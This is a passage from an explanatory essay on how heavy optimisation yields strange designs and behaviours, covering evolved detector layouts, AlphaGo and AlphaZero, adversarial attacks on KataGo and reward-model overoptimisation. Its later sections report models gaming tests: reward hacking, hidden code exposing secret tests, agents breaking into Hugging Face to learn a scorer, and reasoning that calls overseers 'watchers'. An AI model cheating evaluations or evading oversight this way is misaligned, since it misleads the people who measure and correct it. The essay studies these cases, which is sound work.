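More recent searches have tackled problems that human experts had already worked on for decades. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space by sending laser light along two 4-kilometre arms at right angles and comparing the results. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better layouts of lasers and mirrors. On the Caltech Experimental Gravity page *Generative Optical Design*, Adhikari's research group estimates that people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in some 60 years of work.

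The method starts from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable settings, up to 463 of them in the largest grid. Making a mirror fully transparent is the same as removing it, so a program can move from one layout to another by changing the settings gradually. The program, Urania, scored each design by the detector's simulated sensitivity over a chosen range of frequencies, with penalties for putting too much laser power through a component. It kept a pool of thousands of designs, improved many of them in parallel, favoured the better ones and removed parts that had no effect. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

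A computer search by Krenn and colleagues found at least 50 detector layouts that outperformed Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, in simulation. The comparison was fair because they first re-tuned Voyager's own settings for each range of frequencies. For signals from the aftermath of a collision between neutron stars, the best layout was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that can pick up signals from 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should record many more events.

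Rana Adhikari, who had led the team optimising LIGO's design in the 2000s, described the first outputs in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. "They were too complicated, and they looked like alien things or AI things," he said, adding that they had no sense of symmetry or beauty. He said he would have called even the cleaned-up version ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

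Much of the mess did nothing, however. The automatic clean-up usually removed most of the lasers with little loss of sensitivity. The search had started from random settings, and useless parts that don't lower the score can stay in the design. Some of what looks alien in a raw result is therefore left over from the starting point and has no function.

What remained took months to understand. Adhikari's team found that one design sent the light around an extra 3-kilometre ring before it reached the detector, probably using a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried. Most of the layouts that Krenn and colleagues examined feed laser light into the arms from the side, which LIGO doesn't do. This arrangement responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does, allows weaker lasers and leaves one fewer thing to control. Krenn's team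 explains three designs in detail, and for the least intuitive one it gave up half the sensitivity to get a simpler setup that it could follow.

These detectors exist only in simulation, and the main comparisons excluded thermal noise, the tiny jitter of warm mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for their simplified designs, they found far too much in those with very short light paths, so they raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. Adhikari estimates that these ideas could have improved the existing LIGO by 10 or 15% had they been available when it was built. That is a large gain for such a machine, but much smaller than the figures for new layouts.

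A different design from Mario Krenn's group has been tested in the laboratory. It entangles two particles of light that have never met, linking them so that they share one quantum state. Physicists had known a way to do this since 1993. Krenn's student Soren Arlt ran a program that adjusted an abstract model of an optical experiment until its output matched the desired state. The resulting setup looked nothing like the known one. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta. The new setup was simpler than the 1993 design and used ideas from a separate area of optics. Krenn's group confirmed the design mathematically, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

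### Wireless chips

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton designs the parts of wireless chips that handle radio signals, such as antennas, filters and signal splitters. An engineer normally adapts a known type of circuit. As Princeton University (2025) explains, Sengupta's group starts from the required performance and works backwards, which engineers call inverse design. In work published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, a neural network predicted how a given pattern of metal would affect a signal, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the patterns and kept those with the best predicted performance. The group manufactured a handful of the designs, and they worked.

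"Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta told The Engineer, describing the structures as complex and random-looking. His first remark needs qualifying, because the equations for radio waves in metal are well known and anyone with the right software can check how a pattern behaves. But people lack a short account of what each part of the pattern does that would help them design the next one by hand. The claims of better performance come mostly from the group and its university. SciTechDaily reports that the method also produces faulty designs that human designers have to correct.

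### Telling a discovery from an exploit

The spinning robots and the weightless landing are both strange results with high scores. The robots did better than the textbook design, but the landing would have killed the pilot. Only the robots' method still works when the test changes in ways that shouldn't matter. A robot that spins its way to the light still gets there when it moves faster or has slightly different motors. If the simulator can store larger numbers, the landing's score drops from perfect to the worst in the set.

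The detector project produced both new designs and nonsense. Krenn and colleagues calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies in each range. When they used fewer, Urania returned what they call "pathological solutions", with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the tested frequencies. Such a detector would score very well but miss nearly everything between those frequencies. The finer set of test points made the difference, since the researchers, search program and physics were the same in both cases.

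How odd a result looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it works. Scores that were too good too early exposed the problem with the landing software, and the narrow peaks would show up on any detailed graph. Thompson's circuit passed when the test was changed in some ways and partly failed when it was changed in others, as much real engineering does when it leaves the laboratory.

Changing the test works only if the designers think of the right change. William Punch and a group of physicists used a well-checked model of the forces between carbon atoms to search for low-energy arrangements. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the search then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Yudkowsky predicts something similar for the owner of the cauldron. But in other stories from the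 same collection, including Sims's falling creatures, one or two fixes were enough.

A search that uses a learned model in place of a simulator has an extra source of error, because the model can be wrong in ways that the simulator isn't. Ruiz-Gonzalez and Krenn (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, train a neural network to imitate a slow detector simulator and search with the network, which is much faster. They then check the resulting designs on the simulator and use the results to train the network further. This check should catch designs that merely exploit the network's mistakes, but it can't detect mistakes in the simulator itself.

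### Move 37

Board games remove most of this difficulty. Their rules define winning completely, so a program that wins with strange moves has still done what its designers asked, and the strangeness can't come from a badly chosen objective.

The best-known example is from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver et al., 2016) had described how the program worked. One neural network learned to predict expert moves from many human games. AlphaGo then trained further by playing against itself, scored only by who won, and a second network learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position. During a match, AlphaGo started from the moves that the first network rated as likely, played out many continuations and searched further along those that led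 to good positions.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players normally make this kind of move on the fourth line or lower. Some commentators took it for a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and went on to win the match by four games to one.

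DeepMind's team found that the network trained on human games had given the move about a 1-in-10,000 chance of being chosen by a human player. This is an unusually direct measurement of strangeness in the sense used for best-of-*n*, which is improbability under a model that imitates people. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were still free, so the network's estimate was about 30 times lower than the chance of picking that point at random. AlphaGo played the move because the results of looking ahead outweighed that low estimate.

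A probability of 1 in 10,000 is less exotic than it sounds. If 300 of the free points each had that probability, together they would account for 3% of human moves, and people would play one of them every few dozen turns. Most of those moves would be bad. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both improbable and strong. Lee did the same in game four, where his move 78 led to his only win of the match. AlphaGo had reportedly put that move's probability at about 1 in 10,000 too.

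Players could understand move 37 once they had seen how the stone helped later in the game, and professionals then studied the play of AlphaGo and its successors closely. Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). After AlphaGo, the players' moves improved, as judged by a strong program, and departed from earlier play more often. Much of what looked alien in 2016 was therefore play that people could learn but hadn't yet tried.

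### Chess without human teachers

AlphaGo started from human games, which might explain why people could make sense of its play. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess without human games. It was given only the rules and learned by playing itself, starting from random moves and scoring only wins, draws and losses. If hard search naturally leads away from human ideas, AlphaZero's play should show it.

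McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network. For a large number of chess positions, they recorded the activity in the network's layers and the value of a concept that people use, such as material balance or king safety. They then tested whether a simple formula could predict the concept's value from the activity. For many concepts it could, and the predictions improved as training went on. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik also compared versions from different stages of training. He saw an understanding of material develop first, and of subtler matters such as king safety later, which is roughly the order in which people learn.

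AlphaZero's choice of openings developed in a less human way. In the earliest recorded human games, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and first moves became more varied over the centuries. AlphaZero began by trying every first move about equally and narrowed its choices as it improved. Even so, grandmasters use many of the openings it settled on.

The method has two limits. If a formula can read a concept from the network, the information is present, but the network may not use it to choose moves. And researchers who look for human concepts can find only those, so a good match on king safety reveals little about what else the network may contain.

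In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players might not know. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered, and looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and if a weaker version of AlphaZero played better on related positions after learning from examples of it.

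Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and tried a fresh set. All four did better the second time. The ideas often combined plans in ways the players found unusual, with little regard for rules of thumb about what a piece is worth. Four players and a small number of puzzles are weak evidence, and some of the gain may have come from practice or luck. The second condition also removed any concept that didn't transfer to another network, which may have included the strangest ones. Still, the study gives some reason to think that grandmasters can learn at least part of what AlphaZero had learned and people hadn't.

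### Beating the superhuman players

Go programs stronger than any human also have weaknesses that hardly any human would have. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for such weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs available, and found them by training an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of it.

Their first attack relied on a technicality. Computer Go often uses a scoring rule under which even hopeless stones count unless the opponent captures them. The attacking program secured a small corner, left some hopeless stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game before it had captured those stones. Because they were still there, the territory didn't count for KataGo, and it lost a game that any human would say it had won.

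After the researchers blocked that trick, they found a second attack that wins under any standard rules of Go. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo appears to evaluate the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and then loses a large number of stones. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, though ordinary amateurs can beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

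KataGo's objective was still winning, and nothing was wrong with that. During play, though, it relies on a learned estimate of who is ahead, and this estimate is a proxy. It had been accurate in the millions of games that KataGo played against itself, where ring-shaped groups of this kind must have been rare. The attacker searched for positions where the estimate was badly wrong, as Feldt's landing software found the number that broke his simulator. (Images altered to fool classifiers work on the same principle.)

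The weakness has been hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. One trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, another alternated between training new attackers and training against them, and the third used a different type of network from the usual one. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. A program that is superhuman on average can therefore have a flaw that even a weak opponent can exploit and that ordinary strong play may never reveal.

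### Proofs that a computer has checked

A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean. Such a proof can be correct even if nobody finds it natural, just as a game can be won with moves that nobody finds natural. A search for Lean proofs could in principle return thousands of valid steps that no mathematician can follow.

An early case, from January 2026, was less strange. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, and Aristotle, a proof-finding system by the company Harmonic, together settled number 728 in a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns when one product of factorials divides another. The systems produced a Lean proof, which Nat Sothanaphan translated into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) so that more people could read it. The proof's main tool is a theorem about binomial coefficients that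 Ernst Kummer proved in 1852.

The mathematician Terence Tao commented at the time that similar results, proved by similar methods, already existed. He was more interested in how quickly AI tools could now write and rewrite an explanation of a proof. If they can also do this for harder results, an unreadable first version matters less, because the tools can then search for a clearer one. But one short argument about factorials is little evidence about long proofs, and a fluent explanation may still fail to convey why the result is true.

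A computer check also confirms only that the proof is valid for the statement someone typed in. Erdős's original wording of problem 728 was faulty, and mathematicians had to work out what he meant before a solution could count. A system that proves a badly worded version of a problem produces a valid proof, but it doesn't solve the intended problem.

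## What has hard optimisation done to language models?

No program can check whether a summary is good or an explanation is clear in the way that Lean can check a proof. For tasks like these, developers train a reward model on human judgements and use its scores as the objective. By 2020, researchers at OpenAI had found that optimising a language model too far for these scores made its summaries worse, as judged by people.

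### How a reward model works

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked with posts from the discussion site Reddit. Paid labellers saw a post with two summaries of it and picked the better one. The reward model takes a post and a summary as input and outputs a single number, *r*. Its training minimises the average of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

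The function σ turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If one summary scores a point higher than another, the reward model in effect predicts that a labeller will prefer it 73% of the time. A lead of three points corresponds to 95%.

The researchers then take a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written summaries and train it with reinforcement learning to increase these scores. They add the KL penalty described earlier, with strength β. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

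Training on human feedback works when the optimisation is moderate. Labellers preferred summaries from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to ones people had written 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback about 65% of the time.

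The final reward model also judged summaries about as well as a labeller did. On summaries of news articles, a kind of text it had not trained on, the larger version agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. But this comparison covers only the kind of summary a model produces after moderate training.

### Summaries that no person would write

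To find the limit, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, with different values of β. Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to labellers, but with heavier optimisation their preference fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, higher scores from the reward model went with worse summaries.

One post came from someone whose landlord had left a fridge broken for a month. The heavily optimised summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest is a complaint about the effect on the lease and a misspelt plea for help. Another post came from a man who only wanted to learn gymnastics, and its summary describes him as stubbornly putting it off. All eight published samples contain a triple question mark and the phrase "negatively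 effecting", and all eight end with some version of "pls".

These summaries are extremely improbable under the human prior. The model that produced them had moved 250 nats from its starting point, whereas best-of-$10^{30}$ moves a model only 68 nats. Best-of-*n* would need about $10^{109}$ draws to move it as far. The summaries were meant to be shorter than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the model had moved more than 5 nats per token. On a geometric average, each token had become about 180 times as likely as it was at the start.

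Stiennon and colleagues note, however, that the samples keep the rough gist of each post, presumably because the reward model still gave low scores to summaries about other subjects.

The pleas may have come from a bias in the reward model. The researchers took human-written summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher about two times in three, while their 6.7-billion-parameter one did so only about one time in four. The heavily optimised summariser had trained against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which may well have had the same bias. Many Reddit posts do ask for advice, so a closing question is often a fair sign of a faithful summary. Training seems to have made the summariser repeat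 several such signs in every summary, whether or not they fitted.

ROUGE, an older automatic score that measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one, is a cruder proxy for quality than a reward model. When the researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries and kept the one with the best ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model.

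### Where the score peaks

Collecting enough human judgements to trace this rise and fall precisely would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and optimised language models against these proxies. The gold model could then score every result cheaply.

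They write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for each method of optimisation:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α describes the early gain, and β, which earlier stood for the strength of the penalty, now describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well.

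The position of the peak depends on α and β. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β. If the formula keeps holding, the gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Larger reward models have a smaller β, so the peak comes later and is higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was roughly the same for every size. If a larger reward model lowered β enough to raise α/β from 3 to 4, the peak would come at 7.4 times the KL divergence and the best gold score would about double. A larger language model made much less difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

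One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how selection can go wrong. The reward model in this example had only 12 million parameters.

| Answers drawn | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with a description | 0.90 | −0.34 |
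| 3,000 | A bore hole, with a description | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, with a description | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten draws, the chosen answer was right, but with more draws, wrong answers written as dictionary definitions replaced it. These sound more like a pupil bluffing than anything alien. Even the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is a proxy too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, and that the pattern for one question is much less tidy than the average over many.

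They attribute the fall to optimisation pushing answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The errors described earlier, where value and error follow independent bell curves, would not make the gold score fall.

A KL penalty didn't improve the best gold score at a given distance. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and his co-authors warn that other training settings might give a different result. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same proxy score. The 250 nats of the fridge summary therefore measure how far the text had moved, not how hard the search was compared with best-of-*n*.

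Developers can collect new labels as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. By the same formula, splitting the distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. This assumes α and β stay the same across rounds, which the researchers did not test.

### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but they can also over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so padding is only one of several things that such training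 can exaggerate.

Gao's team found no neat rule for how much the number of labels matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theory, a model that stays within *K* nats of its starting point and learns from *M* comparisons can gain at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the gold scores and *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

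More labels raise the ceiling, but slowly. In the most favourable case, where *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The arithmetic is the same as in the talent contest among a million people. Aouad and colleagues compare the task to picking the highest of many draws from a bell curve with unreliable information about which is highest.

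They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 requests, they drew 8,192 answers and found the highest gold score that selection by the proxy could reach. With the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, a negligible difference. For the two larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better. Growth in direct proportion to *M* fitted badly in every case.

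No human judged these answers, and they all came from the same starting model. Aouad and his co-authors imitated reinforcement learning only by reweighting answers they already had. This design measures how well a proxy ranks normal text. It could not have produced the fridge summary, which required a model whose behaviour had changed.

### Reasoning that people struggle to read

A program can often check answers in mathematics and programming, and developers now use such checks as rewards on a large scale. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the reward need not depend on that reasoning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound derivation and a guess with invented working earn the same reward if both end in the right answer.

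R1-Zero, a model published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January 2025, is an unusually clean case. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without first showing it examples of good reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers and the required layout. The model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek tested an extra reward for keeping to one language, readability improved and performance dropped slightly.

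Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported odder habits in a study published with OpenAI in September 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the models' reasoning used words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than ordinary web text does. Some of the unusual words had a fairly steady meaning, such as "watchers", which often meant human overseers. Others changed meaning from place to place and appeared in cryptic phrases like "disclaim illusions". One reader of the published examples guesses that OpenAI's o3 used "illusion" for a mistake it had made earlier, which would be strange but not sinister.

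The unusual words became more common during general reinforcement learning for ability, before any training against deception. The same seems true of "autop", o3's word for the software that ran and graded its tests, according to a commenter in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*, an Alignment Forum discussion of the study. The commenter's best guess is that the model took the word from AutoPrompt, a research method from 2020. This evidence bears directly on optimisation pressure because it comes from tracking a model through its training, rather than comparing models that differ in many ways.

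The strange text may be useful shorthand, like the abbreviations in a doctor's notes. A model would then keep it because it helps to reach the right answer. It may also be harmless drift, since wording that the reward ignores can change without affecting the answers.

The third possibility is a side effect of how training assigns credit. Reinforcement learning usually raises the probability of everything in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing. Unlike drift, this would make a word steadily more likely once it had appeared in enough early successes.

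In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that many, though not the Claude models, produced illegible reasoning and then returned to readable final answers. When the models had to answer using only the legible parts, accuracy fell by 53%, which favours the shorthand explanation. But across repeated attempts at the same question, the more legible ones did no better or worse than the others, which favours drift or misplaced credit.

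The first result is weaker than it looks, because cutting text out of the middle of an argument may do damage even if the missing words meant little. Legibility was also worse on harder questions, as we would expect if the strange wording were a useful shorthand. But harder questions also tend to need longer reasoning, which gives a bad habit more room to build up. The explanations may all be right about different words. "Watchers" behaves like jargon, while a term that changes meaning every few lines would make poor shorthand.

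DeepSeek's result doesn't settle the matter either. The small drop in performance from sticking to one language could mean that switching between languages helps the model reason, but adding almost any second objective to training can slightly reduce performance on the first.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI has published the cause of one strange habit in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. Mentions of the creatures kept rising in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was supposed to be playful and wise. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of other responses.

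OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words, which nobody had intended. The company applied the reward only when it had asked the model for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions increased by nearly the same proportion when it had not.

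OpenAI describes a loop that probably helped the habit to spread. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's own answers as examples for further training, which can compound a small preference, as in the repeated selection described earlier. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

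The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI told the model in its coding app never to talk about goblins or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

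The company was investigating its own product, but its account is detailed and consistent. It shows that a small bias in one reward can produce a habit that nobody chose, and that the habit can appear where it was never rewarded. It doesn't follow that "marinade" has a similar origin. A goblin in a metaphor is also the sort of joke a person would make, so only the repetition is odd.

### Cheating on tests

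Training that rewards a model when its answers pass a check also rewards it for fooling the check. Models now do this often enough to spoil measurements of what they can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts as cheating any attempt to raise a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model's interim submission contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

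METR was trying to find the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The result depended on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
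|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond reliable measurement |

The first figure matches Claude Opus 4.6's, and the last is nearly seven working weeks. The gap is so wide partly because the estimate depends heavily on a few very long tasks, and discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of them. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it doubts that the model is far more capable than its rivals.

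METR reports that Sol's rate of detected cheating was the highest of any public model it had tested with its standard software. It adds that the wording of the task and the instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Earlier tests also show that the rate of cheating can depend heavily on the set-up. In METR's 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks but in only 0.7% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was mainly because the model could see the complete scoring code in the research tasks. When asked, the models often correctly answered that users would not have wanted the behaviour.

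*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests for coding problems so that they contradict the written instructions. A solution that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass counts as cheating and no one has to judge individual cases. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems. Stricter instructions lowered the pass rates considerably, which suggests that some models had treated the tests as the real specification, as a programmer might if a manager's instructions were vague.

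None of these figures comes from varying the amount of training while holding everything else constant. They show that heavily trained models often cheat, but not how much of the cheating comes from the strength of the optimisation. A more capable model also finds more loopholes, whether or not harder optimisation made it more capable.

The most serious case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's investigation, they apparently did this more to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

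### Old tricks and new ones

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the model exploits. In the simplest kind, the model exaggerates surface features that tend to go with high scores, for example by padding or flattery. It can also fake the reasoning behind an answer or exploit the grader's weaknesses. At the other extreme, it interferes with the test itself, for example by rewriting it. They expect models to progress from the simplest kind towards tampering with tests as they become more capable. The categories are useful even if that prediction is wrong, since a weak model with permission to edit its tests may do so without trying the simpler kinds first.

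Almost everything on this list has a human precedent. Students pad essays to reach a word count, agree with an examiner's known opinions, and copy answers and make up the working afterwards. Managers who are paid for hitting a target find ways to appear to hit it. Like the dynamite, these behaviours exploit an objective, but the designers could have used the human precedents to predict them. A language model has also met countless descriptions of such tricks during pretraining, so they are probably common enough under its human prior for training to sample and strengthen them.

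Speed and scale may still make a familiar trick seem strange. A person can cheat on only one exam at a time, and very few people would break into another company to find out how a test is marked. But people do commit burglary, and an outsider can understand this break-in once someone explains it.

Language mixing is harder to classify. Bilingual people often switch languages in conversation, and someone working alone might well do so in rough notes. It looks strange mainly because the reader expects a finished solution. The private vocabulary also partly resembles professional jargon and the words that close friends use only with each other. But jargon is useful because its meaning is stable, and the meaning of "illusions" does not seem to be.

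The fridge summary is the best candidate for an alien result. A person might write any part of it, including the misspellings, but nobody would answer eight different posts with the same grievance and the same plea. Chat logs and essays contain plenty of bad writing, but almost none of it has this fault.

If language models follow the pattern seen in breeding, oddities should collect in traits that are linked to the score but that nobody checks. The reasoning text fits this fairly well, because it became strange while the final answers, which people read and rate, stayed readable. The goblins are an exception, because they appeared where users could see them and spread through several releases before OpenAI found the reward that caused them. Users had put up with the first few, and OpenAI says that one "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming.

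## Why do many heavily trained systems still look human?

Most of what ChatGPT writes is ordinary prose. Heavily trained models explain tax rules, draft polite emails and make the sort of jokes that people make. This would be difficult to explain if hard optimisation usually led away from human ways of doing things.

### Faces with noses

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses computer-generated faces to answer Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with repeats of one perfect moment. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like one, yet image generators don't leave out noses. Nearly all the faces on a website of computer-generated people look normal, though she once saw one made of neon green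 goo.

Grace writes that a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, much as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. A system that learns from a great many examples tends instead to get everything slightly wrong, and she doubts that slight errors would be disastrous.

Her critics reply that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas a search would look for the image that a face detector scores highest. They expect that image to look nothing like a person. They think that asking an AI for an excellent plan is like the search, because a typical plan is no use to someone who wants the best one.

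The generator's training did involve something like a search, however. Its developers trained it against a second network, which learned to tell generated faces from photographs, while the generator learned to produce images that the second network would classify as photographs. It could have learned to produce some grotesque pattern that the second network misclassified. This probably didn't happen because the second network kept learning too, and soon learned to recognise any such pattern as generated. Some people in the dispute predict that the faces would become strange if the second network stopped learning while the generator continued.

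Generated faces are also easy to check. People recognise faces almost perfectly, so anyone can see when a generator has gone wrong. People are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well.

### Pictures of nothing

Researchers have run the search that the critics describe, but on general image classifiers rather than face detectors. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories and evolved images to raise its confidence that they belonged to a particular category, such as starfish or baseball.

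In one version, the search changed individual pixels and produced images that look like television static. After 20,000 generations, the classifier assigned at least 99% confidence to these images in 45 of the categories. In the other version, the search evolved small networks that draw regular patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88%, similar to that for real photographs, but people couldn't tell what most of the images were supposed to show.

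Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, and had good reason to. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had used the same pattern-drawing method to breed images by picking the ones they liked. Many of the resulting images look like real objects, so the method could draw recognisable things.

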